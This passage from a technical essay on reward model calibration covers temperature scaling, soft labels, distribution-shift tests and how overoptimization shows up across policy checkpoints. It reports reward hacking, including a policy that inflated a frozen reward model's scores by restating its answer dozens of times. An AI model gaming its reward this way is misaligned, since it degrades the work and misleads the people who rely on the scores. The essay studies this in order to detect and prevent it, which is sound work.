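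The fitted a is also a test of calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace this use to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 took a value above 1 to mean that probabilities "do not vary enough" and a value below 1 to mean that they vary too much. They also prove that the log-loss is convex in a, so a simple search finds the minimum. The minimum is unique as long as the model gets at least one pair wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as a grows, and the fit pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. This can easily happen with small samples. A reward model that is right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of making no mistake on 20 pairs. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping a at 1 or smoothing the labels slightly.

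### Which corrections keep one score per answer

In a spam filter, Platt's intercept b adjusts for how common spam is. Pairs in random order need no such adjustment. If every pair appears in both orders, symmetry forces the fitted value of b to zero. The mirrored entry has difference −d and outcome 1 − y. Since 1 − sigmoid(−a·d + b) = sigmoid(a·d − b), its loss equals the original entry's loss with intercept −b. The total loss is therefore the same for b and −b, and because it is convex, it is no higher at zero than at either value. If each pair appears only once, in random order, the fitted intercept differs from zero only by chance.

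A nonzero intercept would also be incoherent. With b = 0.4 and equal scores, whichever answer was listed first would have a 0.60 chance of being preferred. With the same b and a = 1, the correction would also reverse the model's ranking of the two answers whenever d lay between −0.4 and 0. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, for any number of options, temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted winner. An intercept makes sense for measuring how much people favor the answer they read first, but the score differences must then be taken in reading order.

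Peng and colleagues kept the intercept when they corrected WildReward. This is legitimate if the margin is the absolute score difference and the outcome is whether the model was right, because neither changes when the answers swap places. On Model A, such a fit gives a = 0.55 and b = 0.18 and reproduces the rates of 0.8 and 0.6 exactly. But it gives the favoured answer a probability of at least 0.55 however small its lead, so a tiny change in scores that reverses the lead can move an answer from 0.45 to 0.55. The correction is therefore not linear in the signed difference.

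A more serious drawback of nonlinear corrections is that the corrected differences may not match any single set of scores. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, and a correction shrinks a difference of 1 to 0.8 and a difference of 2 to 1.2. A then leads B by 0.8, and B leads C by 0.8. If each answer still had a single score, A would lead C by 1.6, which means a 0.83 probability of being preferred, but the correction gives 1.2, or 0.77. To avoid such conflicts for all possible differences, a correction h must satisfy h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y), and the only increasing functions that do so multiply by a constant. Isotonic regression generally doesn't satisfy this equation. Its probabilities may be better for predicting choices between two answers, but a developer can't convert them back into scores for training a policy.

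Applying a nonlinear correction to individual scores instead of their differences, for instance by compressing the highest scores, keeps one score per answer. But the result depends on a constant added to all of a prompt's scores, which training doesn't determine. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities before correction, but it could move every answer into the compressed range.

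### Best-of-N returns the same answers

Multiplying all scores by a positive constant doesn't change which answer scores highest, so best-of-N selects the same answer for every N. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected true reward of best-of-N depends only on N and on the average true reward at each score quantile. Any strictly increasing transformation, including a nonlinear one, keeps each answer at the same quantile and so leaves the expected true reward unchanged.

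Rescaling a reward model's scores can greatly reduce its calibration error. The earlier reward model, which gave its higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.95 on every pair but was right only 60 percent of the time, has an ECE of 0.35. Multiplying its scores by 0.14 lowers that probability to 0.60 and the ECE to zero. Best-of-N still selects the same answers, so the correction can't reduce overoptimization there.

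The same is true of training methods that use only the order of the scores. Peng and colleagues tested WildReward by drawing eight responses per prompt from a language model and training that model to prefer the highest-scored response to the lowest-scored. The language model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the responses. Rescaling either reward model's scores would have produced the same training pairs.

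The scale of a reward model's scores matters when the selection rule combines them with something else. If a developer averages the scores of two reward models, or subtracts a penalty for length, shrinking one model's scores gives them less weight and may change which answer is selected. A correction that uses more than the score, such as one that lowers the scores of long answers, can reorder answers even with a single reward model. A developer needs this kind of correction if the reward model ranks answers wrongly.

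### Inflated scores weaken the KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, as noted earlier, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. More generally, if a reward model's scores are c times too large, the objective becomes

c × average score − β × KL = c × (average score − (β/c) × KL)

The factor in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so training with inflated scores has the same optimum as training with correct scores and a penalty coefficient of β/c. According to the fit above, Model A's scores are about 1.5 times too large, so with β set to 0.1, the effective coefficient is 0.066. For two answers with a true score difference of 1.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by about 18 million instead of the 60,000 calculated earlier. An underconfident reward model makes the penalty stronger than the developer intended.

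*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the ideal policy as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence. Inflated scores therefore overstate the evidence. Calibrated scores also give β a fixed meaning. If people prefer one answer to another by odds of 3 to 1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between those answers by 3 to the power 1/β.

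This equivalence concerns the objective, and training may not reach the optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related case, in which repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the newly trained one should give, after k rounds, the same ideal policy as a coefficient of β/k. In experiments, the proxy reward followed this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements than with a smaller β. Rescaling is a closer match because it multiplies the whole objective by a constant, but that constant can still interact with settings such as the training step size.

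Many training pipelines also cancel the effect of rescaling the scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If the scores double, β then doubles too, and the resulting policy is the same. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation also removes any constant factor. Temperature scaling therefore matters most when β is fixed in advance, for example when a developer replaces one reward model with another and keeps the old coefficient.

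### Separate corrections for domains and prompts

A single temperature can't repair errors that cancel between domains. In the earlier example, a reward model gave its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on every pair but was right 85 percent of the time on code and 55 percent on fiction. It is calibrated overall, so the best single factor for scaling its scores is 1. Fitting each domain separately would multiply the code scores by 2.05 and the fiction scores by 0.24, calibrating the model in both.

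The correction multiplies the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same factor, so best-of-N still returns the same answers. Comparisons across prompts change, however. A one-point improvement on a code prompt now counts 8.6 times as much in the average score as a one-point improvement on a fiction prompt, whereas before they counted equally. With a fixed β, the policy moves further from the reference policy on code and stays closer to it on fiction. This shift is reasonable if the weak fiction preferences reflect real disagreement, but developers should expect it.

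No temperature makes raw scores comparable across prompts. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if people only ever compare poems with poems and code with code, the data contain no information about how a poem's score should relate to a program's. Peng and colleagues found a sign of this on 948 chatbot responses. Across the whole set, reward models trained on pairs were significantly worse than WildReward at scoring the responses that satisfied users above the others.

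Separate corrections also need more labels. For Model A, 1,000 independent pairs determine a with a standard error of about 0.06. Splitting them evenly across five domains of similar difficulty leaves 200 pairs per domain and raises the standard error to about 0.13, so a fitted factor of 0.66 could easily come from a true one of 0.5 or 0.8. Fitting a separate factor to each prompt is impossible for new prompts, which have no labels. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative in which a neural network predicts the temperature from the input. If the input is only the prompt, the rankings of answers to that prompt don't change. If it includes both answers, the network can give every pair a different temperature, and there may again be no single set of scores that fits all the probabilities. All these corrections also depend on the pairs used to fit them, and may stop working as the policy changes.

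### Soft labels and scoring rules

Other methods aim for better probabilities during training, when they can also change which answer the model prefers. The simplest replaces each pair's majority label with the share q of annotators who chose the first answer, called a soft label. The loss for the pair is then

−q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

With soft labels, the loss is the average log-loss over the individual votes, so it is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the vote share q. Majority labels push predictions away from one half because they overstate agreement. Soft labels don't remove all overconfidence, because a pair on which all four annotators agree still has a label of exactly 1.

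In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues compared soft labels with reinforcement learning that uses a scoring rule as the reward. They trained two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to read a pair of answers and state the probability that the second is better. One version of each model learned from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each by imitating text that contained the vote share. The other learned from 50,000 pairs with one vote each and received a reward of either 1 − (p − y)² or a logarithmic score. Like the Brier score and the log-loss, both rewards favour accurate probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied all the votes. The test set had 1,000 pairs, and the baselines took the probability from the untrained model's internal scores for "A" and "B", with and without temperature scaling.

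| | Agreement with majority | ECE | Brier score | Squared error against vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.116 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.084 |
| Gemma, soft labels | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Gemma, Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Qwen, untrained | 73.8% | 0.210 | 0.213 | 0.178 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 74.0% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 0.117 |
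| Qwen, soft labels | 82.6% | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| Qwen, Brier reward | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.089 |

On Gemma, temperature scaling left agreement unchanged, as it must, and had the lowest ECE in the study. The Brier reward's ECE was slightly higher, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs, but it raised agreement by more than six points. Its better Brier score therefore comes from telling pairs apart, which no rescaling can improve. On Qwen, the Brier reward improved both calibration and agreement. The logarithmic reward did worse than the Brier reward on every measure in the table, for both models. Li and colleagues suggest that its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

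The last column best measures how well the models predict a divided vote. If the Brier scores used individual votes, they would exceed that column by about the same amount for every method, equal to the average disagreement within pairs. The excess varies from 0.018 to 0.047, so the Brier scores probably use majority labels, which penalize a prediction of 0.7 even when it matches the vote share. Measured against vote shares, the Brier reward's lead over temperature scaling on Gemma is much narrower (0.076 versus 0.084).

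The experiment doesn't show that a scoring rule is a better objective than soft labels, because one version had ten times as many pairs for the same number of votes, which may explain much of the gap. The soft-label version was also at a disadvantage because training it to imitate text penalized "0.1" and "0.6" equally when the target was "0.7". On about 1,000 pairs, each labelled by three human experts, Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for GPT-4. This measures accuracy, so the evidence on calibration comes entirely from Gemini's votes.

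These models also can't directly replace a reward model, because they don't score single answers and their probabilities can depend on the order in which the two answers appear. Untrained Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 79.6 percent of pairs, and training with the Brier reward raised this to 89.3 percent. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this problem, since there is no order to affect its scores.

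### Learning how strong a preference is

ResponseRank keeps one score per answer and adds information about the strength of each preference, such as how quickly the annotator chose or how many annotators agreed. Such signals are hard to compare across people, since some annotators are simply slower. The method therefore only ranks comparisons within a group, for instance those by one annotator, from the strongest preference to the weakest. If s₁ and s₂ are the preferred answer's score lead in the stronger and the weaker of two comparisons, training maximizes

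e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

This is the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking, with a fixed item of score 0 in last place to keep the leads positive. If a group has only one comparison, only a factor like the second one remains, which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on 30 random splits of MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair. Using agreement between annotators as the signal raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched the final accuracy of that training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Annotators' statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response times performed poorly. They did not test a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels, which would use the same four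 votes, so it is unclear how much of the 3.0-point gain is due to the ranking.

Thies and colleagues say ResponseRank produces better-calibrated probabilities, but the evidence is indirect. The results on MultiPref and RewardBench 2 are accuracies. In simulations with known true scores, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and predicted sizes of score differences. With noisy simulated choices, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.68, and accuracy rose from 76.9 to 80.8 percent. Doubling every predicted score wouldn't change the correlation, so it can't detect overconfidence.

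The ranking objective can move the probabilities away from the true rates. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer in every comparison, and the strength signal is pure noise. For groups of two, the average value of the formula above is then highest at a score difference of about 0.53, which gives a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.70. Informative signals and larger groups will shift the result by different amounts, so a reward model trained this way still needs a calibration check, and probably a fitted temperature, before anyone relies on its probabilities.

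## Testing whether calibration survives a change of prompts, answers or policy

A reward model that is calibrated on one set of pairs may not be calibrated on another. The earlier reward model, which gave its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 on both code and fiction, was calibrated only because the test set contained equal numbers of each. If four out of five users ask for fiction, the model is right only 61 percent of the time and overconfident by 0.09, even though its scores and people's preferences haven't changed. New data may also contain pairs unlike any in the training set, and training hasn't fitted the model's scores to people's choices on such pairs.

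Reward models are used under three kinds of distribution shift: prompts from a new domain, answers from another source, and answers from a policy trained against the reward model's scores. A test that changes only one of these at a time can show which change made calibration worse.

### New prompts and new sources of answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested changes of prompts and changes of answers separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. To change the prompts, they trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on comparisons of news article summaries, labelled by the same workforce. To change the answers, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. They measured only accuracy, but the same design works for calibration.

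To test calibration on new prompts, a developer samples prompts from the new domain, draws answers from the same policy as before, and collects labels under the same instructions. The developer then compares the calibration error with that on the original test set, or compares average confidence minus accuracy if there are few pairs. A change in the Brier score is harder to interpret, because people may disagree more in the new domain.

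A correction fitted in one domain may improve or worsen calibration in another. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this for a language model with an extra layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems and applied it unchanged to four other domains. ECE fell in all four, for example from 0.118 to 0.088 on graduate-level science questions and from 0.162 to 0.142 on code. Some of these changes are hard to distinguish from noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 on that many answers. The remaining error on code is far above that level, so it is clearly real. Before the correction, code answers with a probability above 0.9 were correct only 74 percent of the time. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE to 0.090. When they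 took the probabilities from an ordinary language model's output instead, the correction fitted on mathematics made calibration worse in all four domains.

Testing a new source of answers requires mixed pairs, in which one answer comes from the old source and one from the new. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every answer from the new source because of their formatting. The bonus cancels when both answers come from the new source, so a test set of only such pairs would show no error. In a mixed pair that divides people evenly, the reward model gives the new source's answer a 0.62 probability of being preferred. The check should list the new source's answer first in every mixed pair. Otherwise, overestimates in one order can cancel underestimates in the other, as in the earlier example of a length bias.

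### Translated and scrambled summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of calibration under both kinds of shift. They tested one small reward model, built on the DeBERTa language model, on pairs of English summaries that people had compared. To create the shifts, they machine-translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the labels the same.

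| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (answers) | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

If the model was overconfident in every bin, the last column is its average confidence. On that assumption, translating the posts lowered confidence by nearly 6 points and accuracy by only 2, so the model became somewhat less overconfident. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost 7 points but confidence by only about 1.

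LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at gradually increasing rates. On mildly corrupted summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration was poor. The translated summaries gave results similar to those at a corruption rate of about 15 percent. On heavily corrupted summaries, calibration was excellent, better than on intact text, because confidence had by then fallen along with accuracy.

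A low ECE on heavily corrupted text therefore doesn't show that a reward model can tell better answers from worse ones. If the model gives two strings of nearly random words about even odds, it will be right about half the time, so its ECE will be close to zero. It then behaves almost like the model that always gives 0.5 and has hardly any resolution. LeVine and colleagues add that the original labels may no longer hold for such text. Mild shifts are more dangerous because the answers still look familiar enough to get confident scores. An optimized policy usually writes fluent text, so its answers may well be shifted in this milder way.

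They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the logarithm of e^r(A) + e^r(B), which should be lower for unfamiliar text. This measure ranked a pair with translated summaries as less familiar than an ordinary pair 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For translated posts, it did so 63 percent of the time. The measure may be weak partly because training doesn't determine the constant added to every score for a given prompt, which changes the measure but not the preference probability. A developer could use it to choose pairs for labelling, but it is too weak to replace the labels.

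### Checkpoints of a policy trained against the reward model

Optimization makes answers more common because they score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. A benchmark with fixed answers, like the one Thies and colleagues used, can't test for this, because the answers that matter don't exist until someone has trained a policy against the reward model. The test has to follow the policy through training:

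1. Before training begins, set aside about 500 prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will learn from.
2. Save checkpoints of the policy at increasing KL divergence from the reference policy, and continue beyond the point where training would normally stop.
3. For each prompt, draw one answer from the reference policy and two from every checkpoint.
4. Ask people to compare one of each checkpoint's answers with the reference policy's answer, and the checkpoint's two answers with each other. Hide the source and randomize the order.
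5. For each checkpoint, average the reward model's probabilities that its answer beats the reference policy's answer. Plot the share of pairs in which people preferred the checkpoint's answer against this average.

If the reward model's predictions remain correct on average, all the points lie near the diagonal. If the points move to the right without rising, the reward model is predicting improvements that people don't see. If they turn downward, people like the later checkpoints less while the reward model rates them more highly, which is overoptimization.

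The KL values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would be a reasonable start. Their square roots are evenly spaced, and in a large experiment from 2022, described below, the average score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. With 500 prompts, each observed rate has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.05 is just detectable. Two comparisons per prompt at each of the five checkpoints require 5,000 labels. Mixing pairs from all checkpoints in each batch prevents a gradual change in the labelers' standards from looking like an effect of training.

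Comparing two answers from the same checkpoint detects different errors than comparing the checkpoint's answers with the reference policy's. If every answer from a checkpoint now begins with the same flattering sentence, and the reward model overrates that sentence, the error cancels between two of the checkpoint's answers and appears only in comparisons with the reference policy. But those comparisons could be right on average even if the scores no longer distinguished between the checkpoint's own answers, and further training depends on those distinctions. For pairs from the same checkpoint, the ordinary reliability diagram or the difference between confidence and accuracy is the right check.

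The predicted rate must be an average of probabilities. A common shortcut applies the sigmoid to the average score difference, which gives a different number. If the checkpoint's answer leads by 4 points on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, the average probability is 0.74, but the sigmoid of the average lead is 0.88. The shortcut would make a perfectly calibrated reward model seem overconfident by 0.14 here.

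For best-of-N, increasing values of N take the place of the checkpoints.

### Reweighting existing labels

A cheaper method, called importance weighting, uses comparisons that the developer already has. If the labelled answers came from the reference policy, the developer can weight each one by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The weighted average then estimates the average under the new policy. This method assumes that people's preferences between any two given answers stay the same.

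For best-of-N, the weight of an answer at quantile u is N·u^(N−1). Finding u only takes more answers from the reference policy and their scores, with no new labels. The drawback is that a few answers near the top carry most of the weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give an average about as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

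The weights average 1 over answers from the reference policy, and their squares average N²/(2N − 1), the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1. The effective share of the data is the reciprocal, (2N − 1)/N². At N = 64, this is 127/4,096, or 3.1 percent, so 1,000 labelled answers give about as much precision as 31 unweighted ones. A preference rate near 0.7 would then have a standard error of about 0.08, which is too large for the test to detect most calibration errors.

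If both answers in a pair have to represent best-of-N, the pair's weight is the product of the two answers' weights, and the effective share is squared.

| N | Effective pairs out of 1,000, best-of-N answer against an ordinary one | Effective pairs out of 1,000, two best-of-N answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 191 |
| 16 | 121 | 15 |
| 64 | 31 | 1 |
| 256 | 8 | less than 1 |

Reweighting can test calibration on best-of-N answers when N is small. For N = 64, a developer would do better to collect a few hundred new labels on best-of-64 answers.

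Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy too far for this method. Under the new policy, the average weight equals the average squared weight under the reference policy, and the average log weight is the KL divergence. Since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, the effective share can't exceed e^(−KL). At a KL divergence of 10, it is at most one in 22,000, so 1,000 labelled answers give an effective sample size of less than one.

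Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran into this problem when they used importance weights to retrain reward models. They retrained because a network of limited capacity can't fit every pair, so the network that best fits the reference policy's answers is generally not the best for a later policy, even with unlimited data. Each comparison's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios of its two answers. To reduce variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the retrained models learned from almost equally weighted data.

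For their 1-billion-parameter policy, the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones, according to a larger reward model, did rise from 63 percent with ordinary training to 74 percent with three rounds. But in a separate comparison with one run each, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one raised the share from 59.6 to 67.5 percent without retraining. Adding the reweighted reward model brought it to 68.6 percent with two rounds and 71.7 percent with three. Ackermann and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and because the weights were nearly equal, it is unclear how much the reweighting itself contributed.

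### What people preferred as optimization continued

Stiennon and colleagues ran a version of the checkpoint test in 2020. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, with different KL penalty coefficients, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

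Changing the temperature could not have fixed this, because the order of the predictions for the most heavily optimized policies needed to be reversed. The later reward models were still somewhat useful on trained policies, agreeing with labelers in 62 percent of comparisons between summaries from such policies. ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap, did no better than chance on those comparisons, although it had agreed with labelers 57 percent of the time on summaries from policies without this training.

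A larger experiment in 2022 used chat assistants and reward models of up to 52 billion parameters. On held-out pairs, reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The researchers then examined in two ways what happened when they trained policies against such models.

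"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" split its human preference comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, while the other only evaluated the resulting policy. Their scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher average scores than the other one did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. This check needs no new labels, so a developer can run it throughout training. However, two models trained on halves of the same dataset may make the same mistakes, in which case both will give high scores to an answer that people dislike.

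The researchers also asked crowdworkers to talk with two versions of the policy at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of being preferred. One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The Elo ratings predicted from scores on held-out prompts were well above those calculated from the crowdworkers' choices.

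Overconfidence about the new policy explained only part of the gap between the predictions and the observed ratings. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers scored replies from the crowdworkers' own conversations instead of replies to held-out prompts, so a good deal of it came from a shift in prompts. The researchers also suggested that score differences may not add up. If one policy leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2, the first may lead the third by less than 4.

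The averaging problem may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers either converted average scores into ratings or counted each reply that the reward model favoured as a full win. Both methods tend to exaggerate the better policy's lead, even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions were too optimistic, but that gap is not a reliable measure of calibration error.

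### Retraining on the new policy's answers

The 2022 team attributed the failures at high scores to a lack of data there, so they had crowdworkers compare answers from the newest policies. They added the results to the old data and trained new reward models and policies about once a week. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 percent of pairs from the original language model, 70 percent of those collected with best-of-N, and 67 percent of those from the trained policies. Good answers are harder to tell apart, so accuracy can decline like this without calibration getting worse, provided the reward model's confidence falls to match.

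To test whether the new data helped, the team trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers and another on the same number of comparisons, divided evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second. Both datasets were the same size, so the benefit came from the kind of answers they contained. But the experiment measured the quality of the policies, so the improvement in calibration that the team expected remained a hypothesis.

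Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of iterated RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from them. The best results came from training the proxy on all the data collected so far and restarting the policy from the reference policy each round. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains became small after about three rounds.

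In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the reference policy kept a much higher true reward, even when the proxy was trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions. More data therefore can't fully explain the improvement, although training the proxy on all four rounds worked better still. Restarting also mattered, because a policy that overoptimized early often never recovered when training continued from the previous round's policy.

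Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of true scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. In every round, the distance between the distributions fell, then rose at high KL divergence, although it rose more slowly in later rounds. They standardized the scores first, which removed differences of scale, so this distance can't be used to tell whether the proxy was overconfident.

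Each round of retraining produces a new reward model with its own errors, which the policy then learns to exploit. A developer should therefore repeat the checkpoint test in every round, using some of the new comparisons held out of training. If those comparisons are also used to fit a temperature, they need to be split again, with one part for fitting and the other for the test.

### Measurements during training in 2026

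Fixed reward models still break down under prolonged optimization. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained against a fixed 8-billion-parameter preference model lost 8.1 points of win rate on a standard chat benchmark between the second and fifth passes over the data when no control mechanism corrected for drift.

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide the most direct recent measurement of calibration during training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, and the reward was their judge's probability that an answer was correct. They checked each of the policy's 25,600 training answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. Over the whole run, the judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 in a parallel run whose judge used a language model's ordinary output probabilities.

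The first judge remained slightly underconfident throughout the 100 training steps, with its average probability always 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's actual accuracy. This stability is encouraging because the correction had been fitted on answers from four other language models. But the run was short. In the 2022 experiment, the two reward models began to disagree only after about 150,000 samples, nearly six times as many as in this run, though the tasks and models were very different.

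When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were, and its ECE rose to 0.11. They attribute this to the Platt correction, which they had fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. Preference probabilities are less prone to this failure because randomly ordering the two answers keeps the rate at which the first is preferred at one half, however hard the prompts are. The reward model can still be too confident in the answer it scores higher.

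A reward model's average score can closely match the actual success rate while training seriously damages the policy. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen model supplied the reward on problems with checkable answers. Its average score stayed within 0.075 of the share of problems solved for all 257 training steps, yet the policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell. The policy had learned to restate its own answer, and the number of restatements per response rose from about 2 to 68. That number tracked the loss of accuracy far more closely than response length did. A checkpoint test should therefore use held-out prompts, and someone should read a sample of the answers.

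Only the 2020 and 2022 experiments had people judge policies at successive stages of optimization. The recent ones used answer keys or larger reward models, which make it easy to label every sample but can't show how well predictions match people's preferences. For current reward models, the evidence that calibration lasts through training comes mainly from mathematics and covers a short run.

Human labels are too expensive to collect at every training step, so developers need cheaper signals to decide when to collect them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among evaluators, and answers that score unusually high but have little independent support. These signals don't measure calibration, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to save a checkpoint and have people label its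 answers.

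## When calibration would prevent overoptimization, and when it cannot

There is a short, valid argument that a calibrated reward model cannot be overoptimized. But it requires a stronger kind of calibration than the checks described so far can establish, and we can conclude little from it about the few highest-scored answers unless someone has tested them.

### The argument in favour

Fix a prompt, and let R be an answer's true reward and S its score. The premise is that among the reference policy's answers with score s, the average true reward is s:

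E[R | S = s] = s

This is the forecasters' definition of calibration with a reward in place of a yes-or-no outcome. It assumes that R and S share the same units, though a constant added to all of a prompt's scores does no harm. The derivation has four steps:

1. Best-of-N and the ideal KL-penalized policy both multiply an answer's probability under the reference policy by a weight w that depends only on its score. For best-of-N, the weight is N·u^(N−1), where the score determines the quantile u. For the ideal policy, it is exp(S/β)/Z.
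2. The average true reward after optimization is therefore E[w(S)·R], taken over the reference policy's answers.
3. All answers with the same score have the same weight, so replacing each R with the average for its score leaves the result unchanged. By the premise, that average is the score itself.
4. So E[w(S)·R] = E[w(S)·S], and the right-hand side is the average score after optimization.

The true reward then equals the proxy reward at every N and every β. A larger N or a smaller β never lowers the average proxy reward, so it never lowers the true reward, and overoptimization can't occur.

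The premise rules out a decline but doesn't guarantee a gain, because a reward model that gives every answer to a prompt the same score can satisfy it. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-16 gains about 1.77σ, so the gain depends on how widely a calibrated model's scores vary.

The two optimizers are also more similar than their formulas suggest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the ideal policy with the same average score. Results about best-of-N are therefore a fair guide to the ideal policy.

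### The optimizer's curse

Unbiased errors are not enough to satisfy the premise. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if no estimate is biased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

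The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a disappointment of 0.54, instead of the original 0.22, when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, the disappointment is 0.07, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 98 percent of the time.

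An estimate is unbiased if its average for options of a given true value equals that value: E[S | R = r] = r. The premise instead conditions on the score: E[R | S = s] = s. If true rewards and errors are both normal with variance 1, the scores are unbiased, but answers with a score of 2 have an average true reward of only 1. Best-of-16 returns answers with an average score of 2.50 and an average true reward of 1.25. Halving every score gives the Bayesian estimate of the true reward, which satisfies the premise and correctly predicts the average of 1.25. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment.

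Halving the scores removes the disappointment, but best-of-16 still returns the same answers, as it would after any rescaling. A Bayesian adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and another, in an unusual format, scores 2.6 with an error variance of 3. If true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, the estimated rewards are 1.0 and 0.65, so the lower-scored answer is the better choice. A reward model that outputs only a single number doesn't show which scores are less reliable.

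### Why ordinary checks do not establish the premise

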